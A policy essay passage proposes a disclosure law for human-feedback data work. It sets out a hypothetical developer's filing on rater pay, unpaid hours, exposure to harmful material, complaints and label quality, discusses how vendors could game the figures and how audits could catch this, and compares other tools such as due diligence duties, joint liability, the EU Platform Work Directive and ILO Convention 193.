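Developers could reply that they don't need a law to make them care about their own data, because bad labels waste their money and damage their products. *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux et al., 2025), a later commentary, argues that developers have an economic incentive to invest in better pay and instructions. Vendors' conduct supports this argument. Mercor's client guide, *write great instructions*, says that a project's success depends on clear, detailed instructions and that experts work far better when they understand the purpose. The dismissals over AI use also show that someone is checking the work.

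The incentive is real, but a developer cannot easily see how carefully people work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say that current practice relies on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. A developer also cannot readily judge a rater by the finished model, because training mixes the rater's labels with data from many other sources. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adds that the relationship between label quality and later performance is unclear, so it is hard to decide how much careful work is worth.

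Many vendors hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, and Liu and colleagues examined how well this works. Normally, the chance of misjudging a worker falls very quickly as the number of test questions grows. But a worker who earns a bonus for passing has a reason to reduce their effort until they are only just above the threshold. Borderline cases therefore remain common, and adding questions reduces misjudgments much less.

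Liu and colleagues also tested two kinds of hidden question on 90 people on Prolific. One kind contained an obvious instruction, such as to select the first option, and the other looked like any other comparison. The ordinary-looking questions were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones. But because their answers must be nearly certain, they reveal inattention better than they reveal poor judgment or a lack of specialist knowledge on difficult questions.

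A developer's interest in quality also differs from its customers'. If a developer selects raters who agree with its own researchers, its private checks may confirm that the data matches the company's views, while a hospital wants to know whether pharmacists would agree. Private checks may well catch careless work, but they don't help outsiders decide which model to trust, because the hospital still can't tell a developer with excellent data from one that merely claims to have it.

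An interest in accuracy also does not lead a developer to improve every working condition. In the experiment with building entrances, detailed rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, while a bonus worth two-thirds of base pay raised it by 2. A developer that wanted only better labels would rewrite its instructions first and might never raise wages.

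## Designing a disclosure law for human feedback work

The goals of better working conditions and better data overlap only partly, so a disclosure law that pursued both would have to cover the terms on which people work and how they reach their judgments. No existing law requires disclosure of both, but a non-profit coalition, an industry executive and several researchers have proposed most of the parts of such a law.

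### Who would report

The law could place the duty to disclose on developers, vendors or both. Vendors have more direct access to payroll data, but most customers have never heard of them. A sensible law would make vendors supply labour figures and answer for their accuracy, and make developers publish the figures. A standard form would also save work, because without one each client could send each vendor a different questionnaire. By Silva's count, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone have 48 vendor relationships between them.

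The law could use Johnston's threshold for developers, which is based on revenue or users in a country. The threshold for vendors should count everyone they pay in a year, including freelancers.

Lawmakers would also have to choose between a law for AI alone and a general supply chain law. Johnston expects a narrow law to face less political opposition but more complaints that it threatens innovation. A general law could borrow wording from existing laws and add a schedule of questions for AI companies, since a question about time per comparison would not apply to a garment maker. In the United States, a single state could achieve a lot, because two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are incorporated in Delaware.

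Developers should have to report on the people who make the judgments, however many companies are in between, and should cover home workers as fully as office staff. Otherwise developers could move work into homes to have less to report. No developer will have complete figures in the first year, so the form should ask for the share of hours for which the developer has no pay data.

### What the existing proposals would reveal

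The most detailed list is Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), a draft for public comment. A final version is now available, according to Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*. The draft has five questions for the team running a data project and eight for the company as a whole. Teams explain how they set pay, whether it is above a living wage, and whether the rate allows for time spent on training, reading instructions and finding tasks. They also explain how workers can contest rejected work. The company reports where its workers live and what percentages are direct hires, contractors, managed service staff and platform workers. It also reports what help it offers people who see traumatising content.

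Most of these questions concern policies, and a company can describe a policy without giving figures, as Appen's statements show. Partnership on AI also wrote a companion guide for developers' talks with vendors. Partnership on AI's *Public Comment* form explains that the guide doesn't specify expected answers or evidence because arrangements vary so much, and to avoid "setting an arbitrary ceiling". That is reasonable for a guide to a conversation, but a law should require answers that readers can compare.

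Casper, Davies and colleagues approached the subject from an AI safety perspective in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They proposed that developers disclose how they selected and trained the people giving feedback, how they chose the examples, what type of feedback they collected, and how they checked quality and agreement. Their list does not include pay.

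Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company, made a third proposal to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in late 2023. The committee was studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025. Shee modelled his proposal on Canada's supply chain act. He wanted companies to disclose how they collect and label data, the general content of their labelling instructions, whether employees or contractors do the work, and what they do to exclude forced and child labour. He said in an answer recorded on openparliament.ca that this was the first amendment he would make.

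In another answer on openparliament.ca, Shee said disclosure would essentially ensure that millions of workers are protected from exploitation. But his own list would leave out much of his main example, a 15-year-old in Pakistan who needed five to six hours to complete one hour of paid work and earn $2, or 33 to 40 cents an hour. A report on child labour might reveal the worker's age, but if an adult did the same work for the same money, none of Shee's items would reveal the rate.

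Johnston recommends duties and procedures more than specific figures, but criticises OpenAI for not reporting how many incidents it had handled. GIZ suggests adapting existing supply chain duties to data work by requiring lists of vendors, pay figures and contract terms that limit trauma. It also notes that Norway's law, although broad, does not require companies to report pay per task, how often vendors reject work or how much harmful material workers see.

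| Subject | Partnership on AI | Casper and colleagues | Shee | Added by Johnston or GIZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Countries, and shares by type of contract | How the developer selects and trains raters | Employees or contractors | Names of vendors (GIZ) |
| Pay | How the team sets it, and whether it allows for unpaid time | Not covered | Not covered | Pay per task (GIZ) |
| Harmful material | Definition, purpose and support | Not covered | Not covered | Amount of exposure (GIZ) |
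| Complaints | Ways to contest rejections and suspensions | Not covered | Not covered | Rejection rates (GIZ); number of incidents (Johnston) |
| Instructions | Whether the team provides and tests them | Type of feedback | General description | – |
| Quality of judgments | Pilots and matching of skills to tasks | Quality checks and agreement | Not covered | – |
| Forced and child labour | Only among harms found and remedied | Not covered | Steps to exclude it | Due diligence (both) |

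Together, the lists by Partnership on AI and by Casper and colleagues cover almost every subject in the table, but a law based on them would still need to require numbers and the names of vendors.

### A model filing

Suppose a developer called Calder buys feedback from two vendors. Vendor A has offices in Kenya and the Philippines, and Vendor B runs a platform for freelancers. Calder's filing for one year fits on a page and begins with pay, in dollars per hour.

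| Vendor and country | Workers | Median effective pay | Lowest effective pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Kenya | 400 | $2.10 | $1.90 |
| A, Philippines | 200 | $2.00 | $1.80 |
| B, India | 1,500 | $2.40 | $0.90 |
| B, Kenya | 700 | $1.80 | $0.60 |
| B, United States | 300 | $19.00 | $9.00 |

"Workers" means everyone who received any pay for Calder's tasks during the year. Effective pay is a person's total earnings divided by all their hours, including unpaid ones. For example, someone who earned $180 for 80 paid and 20 unpaid hours made $1.80 an hour. The lowest figure covers only people who worked at least 40 hours, so that it doesn't reflect someone who gave up after one slow task.

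The rest of the filing describes the work and the checks.

| Item | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 1,080,000 | 625,000 |
| Unpaid hours | None recorded | 125,000 |
| Share of hours with no pay data | 0% | 12% |
| Hours spent on harmful material | 216,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints received | 96 | 10 |
| Complaints upheld | 41 | 1 |
| Time allowed for a medical comparison | 4 minutes | 40 seconds |
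| Agreement between two raters on the same comparison | 74% | 91% |
| Judgments that experts rechecked | 1,000 | 100 |
| Judgments that experts overturned | 80 | 3 |
| Check on working conditions | Unannounced inspection by outsiders | Questionnaire completed by the vendor |

### Reading the figures, and gaming them

The headcounts show where Calder's workers are and which country's problems a reader should look into. The form counts only people who received pay, because Vendor B could otherwise inflate its numbers by counting registered accounts, as Appen probably does. That definition leaves out people who spent hours on unpaid tests and never got a task, so the form should have a separate entry for their hours.

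The pay table shows that Vendor B's typical freelancer in Kenya earns less than Vendor A's office staff there, and that at least one freelancer earned less than $0.73 an hour, the legal minimum that Appen cited for Kenya. A single average would hide this, because weighting each group's median by its headcount gives about $3.81, more than the median in four of the five groups. Vendor B could raise its lowest figure without paying anyone more, for example by cutting off slow workers before they reach 40 hours. It could also leave its worst-paid people's work in the 12% of hours with no pay data. A large unknown share is therefore a reason to doubt every other figure in the column.

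Unpaid time is easy to understate. Vendor A records none, but its staff may read instructions at home or work through their breaks to meet targets. An outside inspector could ask them whether they do. To estimate freelancers' unpaid time, the vendor could run paid trials that time some people through the whole job. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) tells developers to ask whether such trials include the time it takes to read all the instructions.

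If Vendor A's 600 workers shared its 216,000 hours of harmful material equally, each would spend 360 hours a year on it. If only 150 of them did all of it, each would spend 1,440 hours, or 80% of an 1,800-hour working year. The health risks in the two cases are very different, so the form should also require the number of people who exceed a daily limit. A vendor could report fewer hours by defining harmful material narrowly. Partnership on AI asks each company for its own definition, but a law should supply one.

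Complaint counts are the easiest figures to misread. Vendor A received 160 complaints for every 1,000 workers and Vendor B received four. Vendor B's freelancers may be much happier, but they may also fear suspension or not know where to complain. A vendor that wanted a low count could make its complaint form hard to find. The share of complaints upheld is a little more informative, because a vendor that receives very few and rejects nearly all of them probably doesn't have a working complaints system.

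Vendor B's raters agree more often than Vendor A's, 91% against 74%, but this may be because they have only forty seconds to judge a medical answer and many simply choose the longer one. Vendor A may also receive harder questions. Expert rechecks could show whose judgments are more reliable, but Vendor B has done too few. Its three errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so its judgments could be as unreliable as Vendor A's, which experts overturned 8% of the time. A vendor could also choose easy items for rechecking, or show the experts the first rater's choice. An auditor should therefore draw the sample, and the experts should judge each item without seeing that choice.

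### Checking the figures

Calder's filing should go into a single public register, as Australian statements do, and should use fields that software can compare. The regulator also needs a list of the companies that must report.

The EU already has a fixed form for the public summary that developers of general-purpose models must publish about their training data. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Open Future doubted that the form would deliver the accountability it promises. Enforcement is one weak point. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission can check whether a developer has complied but will not audit the content itself. It can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

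Waiting for complaints would work badly for wages, because workers who fear losing their accounts may not complain. Random checks of pay records would be relatively cheap. Suppose Vendor B overstated the pay of 5% of its 2,500 freelancers. A random sample of 60 records would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If it overstated the pay of only 1%, the same sample would include at least one about 45% of the time. The required sample hardly grows with the size of the workforce, so it would be practical to check even a platform with 100,000 freelancers. A dishonest vendor could leave people off its list of workers, so the auditor would have to compare that list with records from whoever transfers the money.

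### Letting workers contradict a statement

Workers can contradict a filing only if they can see it, so vendors should send each worker the relevant page in a language they read, along with that worker's own record of hours, pay and rejected tasks. The best reason to publish the lowest pay is that a single worker can disprove it with one payslip, which is not possible with a median. If a freelancer in Kenya earned $50 for 100 hours of work for Calder, they made $0.50 an hour, and the filing's lowest figure of $0.60 is false.

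Moderators have used European data protection law to obtain such records, but GIZ notes that many countries in Africa and Asia are still developing their data protection rules. The disclosure law should therefore require developers to include the right to obtain these records in their contracts with vendors. Workers also need to be told about this right. In GIZ's African consultation, few participants knew much about laws meant to help people like them, such as the EU's due diligence directive.

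Anyone who contradicts a company takes a risk. Ana Brandusescu, a researcher who testified alongside Shee, asked for confidential channels and protection for whistle-blowers. For data work, the law would have to override secrecy agreements when someone reports working conditions to the regulator. It would also have to treat a sudden lack of tasks as possible retaliation, because a platform can punish freelancers without dismissing them. Unions and workers' associations should be able to file objections on members' behalf. Once the regulator has investigated an objection, the register should display it beside the disputed figure.

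The penalties should differ for a missing report, a false one and an honest report of bad conditions. A developer that files nothing could pay a fine that grows each week. One that files false figures should pay much more, and so should the vendor that supplied them, if the regulator has any power over that vendor. A developer that reports a vendor's unpaid wages and gets the workers paid should not be penalised for reporting the problem, because that would give developers a reason not to look. Regulators would have to use these powers early, since companies in Britain and Canada have had little reason to fear sanctions because nobody imposes them.

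### Objections

Some of these facts have commercial value. If a rival learned that Calder had just hired 200 heart specialists, it could guess what Calder planned to release. The EU's form for training data does not require developers to reveal trade secrets, as ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains. A similarly broad exemption for labour figures would be a mistake, because a developer could use it to withhold almost anything. A rival could also learn little about how a model works from the wages of Kenyan freelancers. Publishing yearly totals some months late would protect most plans. Vendors' names are more sensitive, but journalists and unions have already uncovered many of them.

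Companies could give more detailed facts, such as contracts, prices, headcounts for each project and individual pay records, to the regulator alone. The regulator could then see, for example, that Calder pays Vendor B $9 for an hour of work for which a freelancer receives $1.80. But the Californian improvements were largest at companies that campaigners and investors were watching, and neither group can act on figures it cannot see. Confidential fields should therefore serve as evidence for the public ones. If pay and exposure became confidential too, workers would depend entirely on how actively the regulator enforced the law.

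The cost could fall hardest on small companies. Johnston accepts that expensive due diligence makes it harder for new companies to compete, and suggests that established AI developers might gain from it. He replies that the laws would probably cover only large companies, and that a phase-in period would give them time to prepare. This is less convincing for a small vendor, which may fall below the threshold but still have to answer a large client's questions. A shorter form limited to headcount, hours and pay would help. The vendor already needs most of those figures to pay people, though it would have to start measuring unpaid time.

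Separate national rules would add to the cost. A witness in parliamentary evidence from Government of Canada Publications argued that laws specific to AI make supply contracts much slower to negotiate, and that uniquely Canadian requirements would discourage companies from deploying AI there. This is a good argument for countries to agree on one form. Calder could then collect one set of figures for all of them, which makes the argument against having a form weaker.

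Publishing pay can also expose workers. If Calder had two raters in Malta, the median and the lowest figure would reveal what both earned. Companies should include groups below a set size, perhaps 20 people, in a regional total. They should not be allowed to omit these groups, because a vendor could then hide hundreds of people by spreading them over many countries. Measuring time more accurately creates a harder problem, because vendors could use the law to justify more screen monitoring. Timing a sample of paid volunteers would give less precise figures but avoid monitoring everyone.

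Developers could also respond by leaving poor countries. GIZ reports that when moderators in Kenya organised for better conditions, Meta moved the work to Ghana, leaving more than 180 people without recourse. A disclosure law would give developers less reason to move if it required the same figures wherever people work. It could also require them to report which contracts they ended, how much notice workers received and whether workers got their final pay. Neither requirement would stop a developer from replacing raters with a model. Johnston admits that supply chain laws may eliminate some relatively well-paid jobs in poor countries and encourage automation, but thinks this is arguably better than ignoring abuse. People who would lose those jobs might disagree, which is a reason to consult them before setting the rules.

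The remaining worry is that vendors will treat disclosure as box-ticking. Numbers are harder to copy from last year's statement than stock phrases, but a vendor can still improve its figures without improving working conditions. Publishing a single score would make this worse. GIZ gives the example of B Corp, a voluntary certificate for responsible companies. It has required 80 points out of 200 overall, so good environmental results could make up for poor treatment of workers. Its organisers announced minimum standards in each area from 2026. A register should also keep pay, exposure and data quality separate, so that Calder cannot offset pay of 60 cents an hour with an excellent agreement rate.

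### Stronger tools

Even with an accurate filing, Calder could keep paying through Vendor B as before. The table compares what other tools could do for one of Vendor B's freelancers in Kenya.

| Tool | What it could do for the freelancer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Make low pay and short deadlines public | Nobody has to change them |
| Due diligence law | Make Calder look for the problem and act on it | Calder may act by dropping the vendor |
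| Joint liability | Let the freelancer claim unpaid money from Calder | Needs a legal right to the money and a court that will hear the claim |
| Procurement condition | Make fair pay a condition of a public contract | Affects only developers that want such contracts |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Nothing directly | Covers only work done in the EU |
| International platform work standard | Require protection against unlawful suspension, and safer work | Depends on Kenya ratifying and enforcing it |

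Participants in the consultations for GIZ's report favoured mandatory due diligence with outside audits for developers rather than individual contractors. The experts interviewed for the report wanted enforceable labour disclosures, as in mining and oil, so that outsourcing would carry economic consequences. The two tools complement each other because a due diligence duty would make Calder investigate the 60 cents an hour, and the disclosure filing would let outsiders see a year later whether the figure had changed.

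Joint liability would give Calder a reason to check pay records even if no journalist or other reader asked about them, because Calder would have to pay whenever a vendor or subcontractor failed to. Garment brands accepted something similar after the Rana Plaza collapse, when they signed a legally binding agreement on fire and building safety. GIZ finds no equivalent in AI. But joint liability helps only with money that somebody legally owes. Many freelancers have no right to a minimum wage or to pay for time spent waiting, so Calder could owe them nothing.

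A government could go further and ban subcontracting. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this for German food delivery, where the upper house of parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly. For data work, such a ban would make it much clearer who is responsible for pay and deadlines. But it would also remove the flexible work that many American data workers value, and a German ban would not protect workers in Nairobi.

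Public purchasing is the quickest option because it may not need a new law. Shee urged the Canadian government to immediately start requiring the disclosures he proposes when it buys AI. A ministry could ask Calder to include the one-page filing with its bid and refuse to consider bids without one. It could also set a minimum for effective pay, so that bidders would have to meet a pay standard as well as disclose what they pay.

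### Direct labour rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers rights instead of asking companies to describe how they treat them. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), the law presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform must prove otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that platforms must also tell workers about automated systems, and that workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them. A rater in Dublin who lost an account because of an automated flag could therefore demand a human review instead of accepting a template reply.

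Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reports that all but four missed it. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) also mentions. About half of the other countries were debating legislation. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries, but only work that people do in the EU.

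The International Labour Organisation's Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work, could protect workers in more countries. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that member states adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, and that it covers data labelling and content moderation. Under the convention, workers can ask for a written explanation and review of automated decisions that seriously harm them, such as suspension or non-payment. Employees must receive at least the applicable minimum wage, but governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed, so a Kenyan freelancer could still earn 60 cents an hour.

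The treaty's safety rules cover the self-employed. Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that an online worker should be able to stop viewing harmful content under this rule. He advised the workers' side during the negotiations. Governments may read "imminent and serious" more strictly than he does.

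The definition of a platform could also leave out some data workers, because a platform must use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate the work. Vendor B would clearly qualify if its software assigned tasks and suspended accounts. Vendor A's offices might not qualify if supervisors handed out the work. The treaty counts companies in a subcontracting chain as intermediaries, so a freelancer whom Vendor B hired through a local agency would still be a platform worker.

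The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and none seems to have done so yet. In September 2026 unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The United States voted against the treaty, the UK abstained and Australia voted in favour. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with detailed guidance, so governments that ratify will have more freedom to interpret the treaty's vague passages.

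NELP's *Federal Bill Would Level the Playing Field for Workers* describes a narrower proposal in the US Congress, a July 2025 bill that would require platforms to tell app-based workers about electronic monitoring and automated decisions. Like parts of the EU directive and the treaty, it would require disclosure to the people doing the work. They have the strongest reason to read what the company sends them and can compare it with their own experience. But a hospital choosing a medical model would learn nothing from it, because none of these labour rules requires Calder to publish how long its raters had for each question or how often experts overturned their answers.
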